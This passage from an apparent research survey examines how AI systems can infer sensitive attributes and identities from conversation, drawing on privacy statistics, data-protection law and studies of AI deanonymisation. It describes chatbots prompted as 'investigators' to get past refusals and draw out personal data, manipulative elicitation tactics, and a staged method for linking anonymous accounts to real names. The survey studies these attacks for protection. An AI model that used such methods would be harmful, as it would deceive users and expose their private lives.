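Bun and colleagues take it as given that someone already knows Mr S smokes. The voters' names and addresses likewise come from a public file. The authors' argument covers how the guesser gets from the input to the conclusion, but not how the guesser obtained the input.

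Suppose Mr S told only his doctor that he smokes, and a receptionist passed this on to a life insurer. The researchers who linked smoking to cancer would still have done nothing wrong. But the insurer would have learned about his cancer risk through a breach of confidence, and the fact that the link came from other people's data would not help him.

The hospital message has the same structure. A language model learned from textbooks, trials and other patients that some diabetes tablets are risky without food, and the writer has no grounds to object to that. The input is the remark about the tablets, which the writer typed to one assistant, perhaps to get advice about meals on a night shift. The smoker argument does not justify using that remark for another purpose.

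The leave-one-out test leads to the same result. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the test using an invented survey respondent called Jessie. The test compares what an attacker would learn about her if she took part with what the attacker would learn if the agency had not collected or used her data. Her record matters because it shows how she differs from the people around her.

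For the hospital worker, one can leave out two different things:

- If the developer deletes everything the worker ever wrote from the model's training data, the model will still read the new message and suspect diabetes. Training on the worker's data disclosed nothing.
- If the worker never sends the message, the model can only fall back on how common diabetes is. The message is what gives the illness away.

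Bun and colleagues were defending a census, where the question is whether taking part exposes a person. The equivalent question for conversation is whether sending a message exposes the sender, and it can, by the test that Bun and colleagues' own side uses.

Calling this disclosure is still open to serious objections. People cannot understand each other without inferring things, and an assistant that did not suspect diabetes could not warn the writer about low blood sugar. Under Dalenius's definition, nearly every sentence discloses something, so a provider could bring the risk to zero only by refusing to read messages. The writer also chose to mention the tablets, and any pharmacist who saw the message might draw the same conclusion. If the worry is that an insurer will charge diabetics more, lawmakers can forbid that directly, however the insurer found out.

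One argument for counting a correct guess as disclosure is that people can only consent to what they can foresee. Someone who mentions tablets, meals and a night shift in a message may not know that together they suggest an illness. Few pharmacists who could make that inference will read the message, but a model can profile a million strangers for a few cents each. Rules against misuse help only people who discover the misuse, and an applicant whom an insurer turns down may never learn why. The harm is the same whether the insurer read the diagnosis in a medical file or inferred it from a remark about meals.

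The assistant is justified in suspecting diabetes because the writer wanted advice that takes it into account, but this does not justify passing the suspicion to an advertiser, or passing on the remark about tablets that would let the advertiser infer it. Whether an inference counts as disclosure therefore depends on who receives the information and how they use it. The objection to Dalenius's definition is still a good reason not to aim for zero gain in what a recipient can infer, so the size of that gain matters.

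### Accuracy minus a baseline

The natural measure is a subtraction:

risk = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it.

Researchers can badly misjudge an attack if they don't subtract the success an attacker could have had without the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested attacks that try to recover a sensitive attribute of someone in a model's training data. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. Much of the apparent success of such attacks came from imputation, which means filling in a missing value from its usual relationship with the other values. The attacker could have done this without the model.

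The hospital message shows how to calculate the gain. Suppose that 8% of adults have diabetes. Suppose also that a remark about tablets and not skipping meals appears in 20% of messages by people with diabetes and in 1% of messages by others. (All these numbers are invented. The earlier estimate of about 30% also used a weaker cue and started from people who had just begun a course of tablets.) Among 10,000 people who each write one message:

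- 800 have diabetes, and 160 of them make the remark
- 9,200 do not have diabetes, and 92 of them make the remark.

Of the 252 people who make the remark, 160 have diabetes. The probability of diabetes given the remark is 160/252, or about 63%. Without the remark it was 8%, so the gain is about 55 percentage points.

The baseline here is the population rate, which is easy to look up and suits a recipient who knows nothing else about the writer. Most real recipients know more. The table shows how the gain changes with what the recipient already knows, assuming the remark is equally strong evidence for each recipient.

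| Recipient | Estimate before the message | Estimate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 8% | 63% | 55 points |
| An insurer that knows the writer's age and weight | 20% | 83% | 63 points |
| A colleague who has seen the writer check their blood sugar | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| The pharmacist who dispensed the tablets | 100% | 100% | None |

The pharmacist learns nothing new from the message. The insurer learns even more than the stranger, although it knew more to begin with, because its earlier knowledge and the remark support each other. Using the population rate as the baseline can therefore understate the risk from a well-informed recipient. The recipient's existing knowledge is a better baseline for deciding whether to send a message, but the sender usually has to guess what the recipient knows.

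A third possible baseline is what could be inferred from other people's data. It suits anything built from many people's records, such as a published table or a trained model, and it is the one Abowd and colleagues approximate. For the training of a language model, the baseline is what the model would infer from the message if its developer had never used the writer's data. The estimate would still be 63%, so the gain from training on the writer's data would be zero. This baseline is right for judging the training but wrong for judging the message, because the intruder has the message in both cases and subtracting the baseline removes everything the message reveals.

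Even with a suitable baseline, average accuracy across everyone can hide the risk to some people. Guessing "no diabetes" for all 10,000 writers is right 92% of the time. Guessing "diabetes" for the 252 who make the remark, and "no diabetes" for the rest, is right for 9,268 writers, or 92.7%. Overall accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but the second method correctly identifies 160 people with diabetes, while the first identifies none. In the census comparison, overall accuracy also differed little (77.9% against 76.6%), but the difference was huge for people unlike their neighbours. Studies of conversation should therefore report the gain in accuracy separately for people with the sensitive or less common value.

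Researchers can also build the baseline into the experiment. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) study attacks on published tables of counts. Before computing the tables, they replace everyone's sensitive attribute with a random value, so it is unrelated to age, sex or anything else the intruder knows. If the intruder still guesses it better than chance, the tables must have revealed it.

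In simulated conversations, a researcher could assign illnesses to the invented profiles at random before a model writes the messages. A guesser who relied only on age and job would then do no better than chance, so any success above chance would have to come from what the simulated person wrote about the illness. No one can do this with real messages, because changing the writer's illness would mean rewriting what they said.

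### Harm from confident wrong guesses

A measure based on correct guesses misses some of the harm. Of the 252 people who make the remark, 92 do not have diabetes. Guessing that they do discloses nothing under any of the statisticians' definitions, but an insurer that believes the guess may still charge them more.

The harm depends on the confidence the model reports, even when the cue and the number of correct guesses stay the same. Suppose the insurer raises the price for anyone it thinks is at least 90% likely to have diabetes. If the model reports the correct probability, 63%, the insurer leaves all 252 people alone. If the model reports 95%, the insurer raises the price for all of them, including the 92 who don't have diabetes. Language models often give a ranked list of guesses without probabilities, so a careless recipient may treat the top guess as fact.

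A wrong guess is also hard to correct. The person may never hear about it, and if they do, they may have to reveal the real reason for the tablets to correct it, which could be a condition they would much rather keep private than diabetes.

Intruders may not check their results. When Abowd and colleagues repeated their attack with commercial marketing data instead of accurate records, it produced 166.1 million matches, of which they could confirm only 41.2%. Many of the other 97.6 million failed because the commercial files had the wrong address, sex or age for the person. Abowd and colleagues note that the attacker may not care about the quality of the matches. If so, millions of people would have a false entry beside their name. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring than statisticians often take it to be, even if an intruder who is usually wrong learns little.

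### Inferred data in law

The test in European data protection law is instead whether the information relates to an identifiable person. The law does not subtract a baseline or require the inference to be correct.

In its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of someone who buys a house for £500,000. House prices are public in the UK, so a third party may infer from the usual relationship between prices and incomes that the buyer earns around £100,000 a year. The regulator treats the inferred income as personal data about the buyer, even if the real income is different.

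This is almost the same as the smoker argument, but with the opposite result. The relationship between prices and incomes comes from other people, yet applying it to a named buyer still creates personal data. The two positions are compatible because Bun and colleagues were asking whether the people in the original dataset had suffered a breach, while the regulator is asking what duties the third party has towards the buyer. The third party may still use the inference if it has a legal basis, and the buyer can ask to see it or have it corrected. The guidance has been under review since the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

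The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection can cover data that reveals such facts only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and a state ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, so the Court held that publishing it amounted to processing sensitive data.

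By the same reasoning, a remark about tablets and meals could count as health data even though it names no illness. But a partner's name usually makes the conclusion fairly certain, while the remark in the worked example supports only a 63% guess. A closer case is C-21/23, from 2024, in which the Court held that customers' orders from a pharmacy selling medicines through Amazon were health data, even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. The Court set no minimum probability, so it remains unclear how weak a cue can be before the extra protection stops applying.

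The EU may also change the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information about a person would not count for a company that could not reasonably identify them. A company that guessed an unnamed chat user's illness could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to the guess.

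The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that the proposals would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data. The EU's data protection authorities also objected. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

Member states then moved away from the proposal. The first sign was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which went to national delegations in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the draft dropped the new definition of personal data, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions. The Council's draft is only a negotiating position, and the final text also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

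The EU split the Digital Omnibus package in two, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half on 7 May 2026, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. The half that would amend the GDPR was moving more slowly in mid-2026, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

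## Who the attacker is

How much a message reveals depends on who reads it, so statisticians choose an intruder scenario before they calculate any risk. The scenario is a set of stated assumptions about what the intruder knows and how it attacks. These assumptions also determine which columns of a file count as key variables.

### Three intruders in the European handbook

Hundepool and colleagues define an intruder by the information it has and by how it uses that information. They call the information an External Archive and picture it as a list of named people with some facts about each. Some of these facts also appear in the released file, and the intruder uses the overlap to put a name to a record. The overlapping columns are the key variables, and the agency treats the remaining columns as confidential. The handbook covers three scenarios:

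- **Spontaneous recognition.** A reader identifies someone without meaning to. For example, a researcher who opens a file of company accounts may recognise the country's largest carmaker at once. Agencies use this scenario for files that go only to researchers, whom they trust not to go looking.
- **The nosy neighbour.** This intruder knows one or a few people well and can pick them out of the file. The archive may have a single record, but a very detailed one. Agencies use this scenario for public files, and may assume that the neighbour also knows the target took part in the survey.
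- **Matching against a register.** This intruder has a public register and tries to link it to the file. The attack works less well if the register is incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, or if it uses different categories from the survey.

Personal knowledge makes a big difference in practice. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran on its 2021 census results. Thirty staff spent some of their spare time trying to identify people. They made 81 claims, of which 40 were correct, and typically needed 5 to 30 minutes for each. Fifty-nine of the claims were about family and friends.

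Suppose the hospital message appears on a public forum. A colleague who knows the rota and which staff come in by tram is a nosy neighbour, and could well recognise the writer. Someone who has only the electoral roll cannot use the message to identify the writer, because the roll does not list shifts, trams or tablets.

### The handbook's eight assumptions

Hundepool and colleagues add eight assumptions to calculate the risk from register matching. Most are deliberately pessimistic, so that the calculated risk is no lower than the real one. Some of the eight hold much better than others when the data is a conversation.

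1. *The agency releases a sample of a population, with weights that show how many people each respondent stands for.* This fails. A single message is not a sample, and a set of donated transcripts has no such weights because nobody drew its users at random.
2. *The intruder's file covers the whole population, so every record has a true match.* This holds for an AI provider, whose account database covers all its signed-in users. It fails for other intruders, though it is still a cautious assumption to make about them.
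3. *The file contains names and a set of key variables that also appear in the released data.* This fails, because nobody can list the key variables of a conversation in advance. The late tram becomes useful only when someone looks up that morning's delays, and a log of tram delays contains no names.
4. *The intruder compares the key variables in the two files.* This needs changing. A language model can compare meanings instead of columns, and connect "on nights at the hospital" with an online profile that mentions a ward. It can also infer a missing value, such as the city, and search for that.
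5. *The intruder knows nothing beyond the external file.* This fails.
6. *A match counts only if it is correct.* This holds for identity disclosure, but it leaves out anyone who already knows the writer's name and wants to learn the illness.
7. *The intruder tries to match every record.* This was pessimistic when each attempt took a person hours. It is realistic now that software can do most of the work.
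8. *The key variables contain no errors, gaps or changes over time.* This fails, because people joke, exaggerate and lie, and a week of nights comes to an end. Like full coverage, it is still a cautious assumption, since errors make correct matches harder.

The assumption that the intruder knows only one file is the most serious loss, because it limits the intruder's knowledge and the calculated risk can be too low when it is false. Suppose a staff directory lists 40 people who fit the job and the city. An intruder with only the directory has a 1-in-40 chance of picking the writer. An intruder who is a colleague, and has also noticed that only two of the 40 have started eating at fixed times, has a 1-in-2 chance, which is 20 times the calculated risk.

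A language model with web access has an even less predictable archive. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, gave anonymised interview transcripts to AI agents with and without web search. Both web search and facts the models had learned in training helped the agents name the interviewees. An agency can check which columns an electoral roll shares with a survey, but it cannot check the web or what a model has learned in the same way. It can therefore no longer use this scenario to decide which details to protect.

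### The motivated intruder

The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, uses a less mathematical test. An organisation that wants to treat data as anonymous must consider whether a "motivated intruder" would be likely to identify anyone in it. This intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet, libraries and public documents. They will also make enquiries, such as talking to people who know the target or advertising for information.

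The ICO's list of obvious sources includes the electoral roll, the Land Registry, press archives, social media and AI chatbots. The guidance updates a 2012 code, and *ICO anonymisation guide aids UK data protection compliance*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, highlights generative AI as one of the sources an organisation must now take into account.

Possible intruders include investigative journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. For valuable data, such as financial records, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law. The ICO thinks doctors and financial advisers with a professional duty of confidentiality are unlikely intruders.

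Cost and time matter because the legal standard behind the test covers only means of identification that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, and it lists cost, time and available technology among the factors. Without that limit hardly any data would be anonymous, since an investigator with unlimited money could identify almost anyone. The ICO adds that organisations should take a method more seriously as it becomes cheaper and more feasible, which means a file can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it.

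The ICO also says that an educated guess about whose data something is does not count as disclosure, even if the guess is right. It applies a looser test to inferred attributes, so a guess about a named homeowner's income is personal data even if it is wrong. A hunch that the hospital message came from a certain nurse would therefore not count as disclosure, but a provider's guess that a user it can name has diabetes would count as personal data.

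EU regulators are moving toward a similar approach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that EU data protection authorities published for consultation in July, separately assesses whether a person is identifiable to each party that may hold the data. For a press release sent to journalists, for example, the relevant reader is an investigative journalist with better research skills than the average person. By this reasoning, the hospital message could be anonymous to a stranger but personal data to the manager who writes the hospital's rota.

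### When a model supplies the skill

Many inferences used to be beyond a "reasonably competent" intruder. Working out the hospital writer's illness and city required knowledge of diabetes tablets, British expressions and tram networks. Few people knew about all three, and hiring experts would have cost far more than most targets were worth. A general-purpose model now supplies this knowledge for a few cents, so a reasonably competent intruder has access to specialist knowledge too.

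A simple calculation shows how this affects motive. If the intruder acts only for money and a wrong guess costs nothing, an attack is worthwhile when

p × V > C,

where p is the chance that the guess is right, V is what a correct guess is worth to the intruder, and C is the cost of making it. In the earlier example, the guess of diabetes was right 63% of the time. In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, profiling one person cost about $4 with human labour and 4 cents with GPT-4. The human investigator breaks even when a correct guess is worth $4/0.63, or about $6.35. The model breaks even at about 6 cents. An advertiser might well pay 6 cents to learn that someone probably has diabetes, so the intruder no longer needs a grudge or a valuable target.

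The ICO gives the example of a supermarket customer who often buys products related to a health condition. Nobody has an obvious reason to identify this customer, but being identified could badly embarrass them. The ICO therefore argues that organisations should also protect data that seems dull. This argument is stronger now, because the lack of a good motive protected people mainly when attacks took a lot of effort.

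The test by d'Entremont and colleagues shows how far the cost of identifying people has fallen. EU law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search records with rival search engines. Alphabet funded the study and provided the data, but did not choose the attacks. A team of six compiled profiles of people who had appeared at conferences, races and other public events, then used Google's Gemini models to look for their searches in the data. In 283 hours of work over three weeks, the team matched 93 people to searches that Google confirmed were theirs. At average EU labour costs, each match cost about €105, excluding Gemini. The researchers judged this too cheap to deter anyone.

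Planning took about a third of the hours, and an imitator could mostly skip it. The cost falls below €60 without planning or a second method that led to no confirmed matches.

Earlier intruders had to do much more of the work themselves. D'Entremont and colleagues also describe a test on two British social surveys in which researchers spent 360 to 400 hours and correctly matched at most 32 people, or roughly 12 hours each. The comparison is rough because the data was different and those researchers already knew their targets had taken part.

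The search study suggests that even if cost keeps falling, some means of identification will not become "reasonably likely", so the test will keep its purpose. The 93 people were fewer than one in a thousand of the 98,501 the team looked for, even though skill cost little. The team lacked information. It could not ask friends or relatives, contact anyone, or use a search company's own logs, and many targets may have left nothing distinctive in the data. Someone testing a dataset today should therefore focus less on the intruder's skill than on what the intruder can find out.

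An intruder can often guess an attribute from the message itself. Naming the hospital writer requires facts about particular people from another source, but guessing the writer's illness requires only the remark about tablets and some general medical knowledge, which the model has. The motivated intruder test covers only identification, so a message can pass it and still reveal an illness to anyone who knows who sent it.

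The EU draft partly accounts for these changes. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), running AI inference on data is one of the "means" that count. Another firm, Freshfields, says an assessment must cover foreseeable technology as well as current tools. A company also cannot rely on its terms of use alone. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that a contract forbidding identification carries less weight than a law forbidding it.

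### The service that receives the conversation

A statistical agency that runs a survey sees everyone's unmasked answers, but statisticians do not usually treat it as an intruder, because the law restricts what it may do with those answers. An AI provider likewise sees its users' unmasked conversations, but it may have commercial reasons to profile those users, and in many cases its own privacy policy determines how much profiling it may do.

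The provider does not need to match conversations to people, because it already has the names on its accounts. In the search study, the outside team had to work out who made each search, and Google then checked the answers against its account names. Google could check most of the 6,878 short groups of searches that the team submitted. The main exception was 1,238 groups from people who had not signed in.

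A motivated intruder test would be pointless on chats that a provider stores with its users' names, since the provider already knows who they are. The provider would only have to infer their attributes, and it runs a model that can do so. Users in Seki and Tahara's study got profiles of themselves just by asking GPT-5.2, and a provider could make the same request without telling its users.

The ICO also tells organisations to consider hackers and rogue employees. Someone who breaks into a provider's systems could get users' names along with their conversations, which is more than the handbook's intruder starts with.

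### A chatbot that steers the conversation

A chatbot can influence what goes into the record, because the user's next message depends on what the chatbot has asked, whereas a survey file is finished before the intruder sees it. Staab and colleagues had shown this influence only with simulated users. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested it on real people in a randomised trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

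The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining four strategies with three open models (two versions of Meta's Llama 3 and a small model from Mistral). They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, and randomly assigned each person to one chatbot. After exclusions, 502 participants remained, or about 42 per chatbot. Participants could talk about anything and knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained its real purpose and let them withdraw.

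The models refused plain instructions to ask users for personal information, but complied when told to act as an investigator or detective. The attack therefore required only a written prompt, with no retraining. The researchers then used a separate language model to count how many pieces of personal information each participant gave away, across 103 categories.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal information obtained | Participants caught giving false details |
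|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Least, often none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked for personal details at every turn | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Answered the user's question, then asked | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also sympathised, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less than direct, more than benign | 4 |

The last column comes from a smaller check of 70 participants who admitted giving false information. Zhan and colleagues compared what these participants had told the chatbot with their Prolific records and could confirm 40 cases. The numbers are small, but the gap between the reciprocal chatbots and the other two malicious kinds is large.

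Participants were uncomfortable in 33.6% of the conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots. One participant felt "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found the chatbots' stories inauthentic. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones.

Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal strategy the most effective, even though it collected less. That is reasonable if the intruder needs true answers and wants to avoid making users suspicious. An intruder who only wants volume would do better to ask directly. The comparison between the direct and user-benefit strategies is less informative, because over half of the direct chatbots answered users' questions first without being instructed to.

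The largest model obtained the most information, partly because it asked several questions at once. Participants noticed that it asked for too much but did not rate it as riskier. The Mistral model often stopped asking after the first few exchanges.

The researchers also gave 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, while 93% and 97.5% of participants disclosed something to the two comparison chatbots. The form was easier to refuse because it had a button to continue without giving any data and asked only once, whereas the chatbots could keep asking. Being able to keep asking helps an intruder, but these differences mean the experiment does not isolate the effect of a friendly tone.

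Each participant had only one conversation, on a university's system, and mostly disclosed facts such as age, hobbies and country. Health and income came up less often. Zhan and colleagues counted only what people said, and did not test what a model could infer from it. Some participants protected themselves with vague answers, such as an age range or "a small city". Vague answers are still cues, so the counts may understate what an intruder could learn.

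A chatbot can also be built to elicit one particular fact. The chatbot in Zhang, Bai and colleagues' *Power of Words* (2025) estimates how willing and how able a user is to disclose something, then picks a tactic based on those estimates. Before replying, it estimates how intrusive its message will seem and rewrites it if necessary. One tactic is to state something false and let the user correct it. A chatbot could tell the hospital worker, "Antibiotics can be hard on the stomach", and the worker might reply that the tablets are for diabetes.

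In a study with 84 people, the adaptive chatbot obtained the targeted fact 73.3% of the time on average. Such tactics roughly tripled the disclosure of targeted facts compared with a discreet chatbot that used none. Users did not notice the manipulation and rated the attacking chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy.

A chatbot can steer a conversation toward answers that let it infer a personal attribute. To find out whether a night worker has diabetes, for example, it can ask whether long shifts make it hard to eat on time. The question sounds like concern and does not mention illness, but the chatbot can use the answer to infer the rest. Statistical agencies do not have to plan for this kind of attacker, because their intruders do not help write the questionnaire.

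### The honest recipient

Some recipients learn a sensitive fact without meaning to. For example, an assistant might consider whether the hospital worker has diabetes only to give safe advice about meals, not to intrude.

Spontaneous recognition is the closest scenario in the handbook. Agencies tolerate it in files for researchers because it is rare and researchers can keep quiet. d'Entremont and colleagues include it in their formula for risk:

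risk = P(attack) × P(disclosure, given an attack).

An attack here includes accidental recognition and leaks as well as deliberate attempts. Contracts, training and audits reduce the probability of an attack by making people less likely to try. With an assistant, that probability is close to 1, because the assistant reads every message to answer it. Rules against snooping do little to reduce this, so we can control only the probability that an attack succeeds and what happens afterwards.

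What the assistant does after inferring something matters because other people can learn of it. The assistant might mention diabetes in a reply that someone else sees on a shared screen, save it as a fact about the user, or include it in a message to a third party. A pharmacist who inferred the same thing would normally forget it or keep it confidential.

An instruction to respect privacy may change only what a model writes. When Wen and Li gave their agents such instructions, some configurations named nobody correctly, but their searches still returned the right person for up to 62% of the transcripts. This is imperfect evidence about honest recipients, because the experiment was about identifying people, and a person can appear in search results without the agent recognising them. But it does show that a system may have found the information even when its answer doesn't reveal it.

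### How the scenarios carry over

The table matches the survey scenarios to their counterparts in conversation, and adds the two attackers that have no counterpart in surveys.

| Classical scenario | Counterpart in conversation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recognition | An assistant that infers an illness while answering | Needs change | It can happen with any message, and the recipient learns an attribute instead of a name |
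| Nosy neighbour | A colleague or relative who reads a forum post or a shared chat | Holds | Detailed knowledge of one person works as well on text as on a survey record |
| Matching against a register | A person or AI agent that searches the web for the writer | Fails | Conversation has no fixed key variables, and the intruder is not limited to one file |
| Motivated intruder | Anyone with a general-purpose model | Needs change | Skill is cheap, so the test should focus on what the intruder can find out, and should cover attributes as well as names |
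| None | The service that receives the conversation | New | It already knows who its signed-in users are |
| None | A chatbot that steers the conversation | New | It influences what the user reveals |

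## From inferred attributes to a name

If someone guesses that an anonymous forum user has diabetes, an insurer cannot use the guess to raise that user's premium without knowing who the user is. Statisticians study this identification step as record linkage, which means finding the records in two files that belong to the same person. Agencies use it on their own data before release to test whether people can be identified, and AI systems can now do something similar with ordinary text.

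### How statisticians match two files

In the simplest method, the intruder links each released record to the record in a named file whose key variables are most similar. This requires choosing how much each variable counts towards similarity, and Hundepool and colleagues note that the right weights are often not obvious.

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter published a method that derives the weights from two probabilities. For each key variable, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. The ratio m/u measures how strongly an agreement supports a match. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a released record describes a female midwife in Sheffield, and the intruder compares it with a woman on a named list who has the same job and city.

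| Key variable | m | u | m/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex: female | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| City: Sheffield | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Job: midwife | 0.80 | 0.001 | 800 |

Rare values count for more because strangers seldom share them by chance. The values of m are below 1 because people move, change jobs and make mistakes on forms, so a disagreement lowers the score without ruling out a match. If the variables are independent, the intruder can multiply the ratios:

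1.98 × 90 × 800 ≈ 143,000.

Agreement on all three variables is about 143,000 times as likely for two records of the same person as for records of two different people. The intruder compares the score with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold count as matches, pairs below the lower one are rejected, and a person checks those in between.

An agency that tests its own file this way measures risk as the share of released records it links correctly. Wrong links do not affect this figure, although they matter to an intruder deciding which links to trust.

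The best-known attack of this kind used film ratings that Netflix had published without names. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second best.

### When the attributes come before the name

An intruder working from a survey file usually identifies the person first and then learns the sensitive attribute. Free text can reverse this order, because the intruder has to infer attributes such as job and city before there is anything to match. From the hospital message, the intruder might infer that the writer is a nurse in Sheffield and then look for nurses there who have written about night shifts. Even the suspected diabetes could help, for example if one of those nurses had raised money for a diabetes charity.

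Inferred key variables are often wrong. In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's first guess was right about 86% of the time for location and 72% for occupation. If the errors were independent, both guesses would be right for only 62% of people (0.86 × 0.72). An intruder who required an exact match on both would miss the other 38%, so matching on inferred attributes has to tolerate errors.

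Once the intruder has a name, everything else in the text becomes a fact about a known person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers found public evidence supporting 10 of them. Searches about illness, debt or a lawsuit could then be linked to an identifiable person. Because the 40 histories were chosen as promising cases and nobody has a list of the true names, the result does not give a success rate for search histories in general.

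### Forum accounts and real names

The largest test of this kind of attack is by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They divide the work into four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns a person's posts into a short description, covering matters such as work, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software compares this description with those of many candidates and draws up a shortlist.
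3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the best candidate, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker scores how convincing each match is and discards those below a threshold.

The first stage creates the key variables, which a survey file already contains. The third stage does much of what the human checker does in Fellegi and Sunter's method, at a scale no team of checkers could manage.

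The researchers tested the four stages on 987 people with profiles on LinkedIn, where people describe their careers under their own names. The task was to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A stalker might also start from a name and look for an anonymous account.

They reported precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall, the share of people with a match whom the attacker links correctly. An attacker who answers only when very sure has high precision and low recall. The table shows the recall of three methods at two levels of precision.

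| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1%, or from about one person to about 445, is partly due to a weak baseline. The classical method reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they had worked at a certain company. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores could not separate those correct matches from the wrong ones. The comparison did not include a method designed by statisticians for this kind of data.

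Language models have a much smaller advantage over classical methods when the data is already in a table. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users, giving the attacker a few of one user's ratings with errors added. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 99.0% of the time and the classical method 98.8%. With two ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2% and Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%, while the classical method scored 56.0% or 60.2% depending on its settings. Much of the danger therefore comes from the models' ability to use text that classical methods could not process.

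In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave descriptions of 338 Hacker News users to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 251 of them and was right about 226, a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

### How easy the targets were

All 338 users, and the people in the larger test, had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. Lermen and colleagues needed these links to check the answers, and they removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers before the attack. But someone who links an account to their LinkedIn profile has little reason to be careful in their posts, and the researchers acknowledge that these users are probably easier to identify than most.

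The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms, which gave the agent little to search for.

To avoid relying on people who had linked their accounts, the researchers also split single Reddit accounts in two and tried to rejoin the halves. One test used only what 9,781 people had written about films, in a large film forum and in smaller ones. At 99% precision, the attack rejoined 2.8% of the accounts. People who had written more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

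Another test used comments on all subjects and left a one-year gap between the two halves of each account. The attack still correctly matched the halves of about a third of the accounts, at 99% precision. But both halves came from the same account, and someone who keeps a second account for private matters may write about different things there.

### When the person may not be on the list

In most of these tests, every target had a match among the candidates. A real intruder seldom knows that this is the case. Suppose an intruder has posts by 1,000 hospital workers and a list of names. When all 1,000 writers are on the list, the intruder names 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, and gives no name for the other 500. Now suppose fewer writers are on the list, but the intruder still correctly names 45% of those who are and gives a wrong name to 5% of all writers.

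| Writers on the list | Right names | Wrong names | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 45 | 50 | 47% | 45% |
| 20 | 9 | 50 | 15% | 45% |

The intruder is just as skilled in each row, but in the last one most of the names belong to innocent strangers. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, T the recall, F the rate of wrong answers for targets with a match, and G the rate of wrong answers for targets without one. Then

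precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

They argue that the rate of wrong answers should be about the same for ordinary profiles as for their test profiles, even if recall is lower. That may be so, but precision can still fall sharply, because if an intruder makes the same number of mistakes and finds fewer people, a larger share of the identifications will be wrong.

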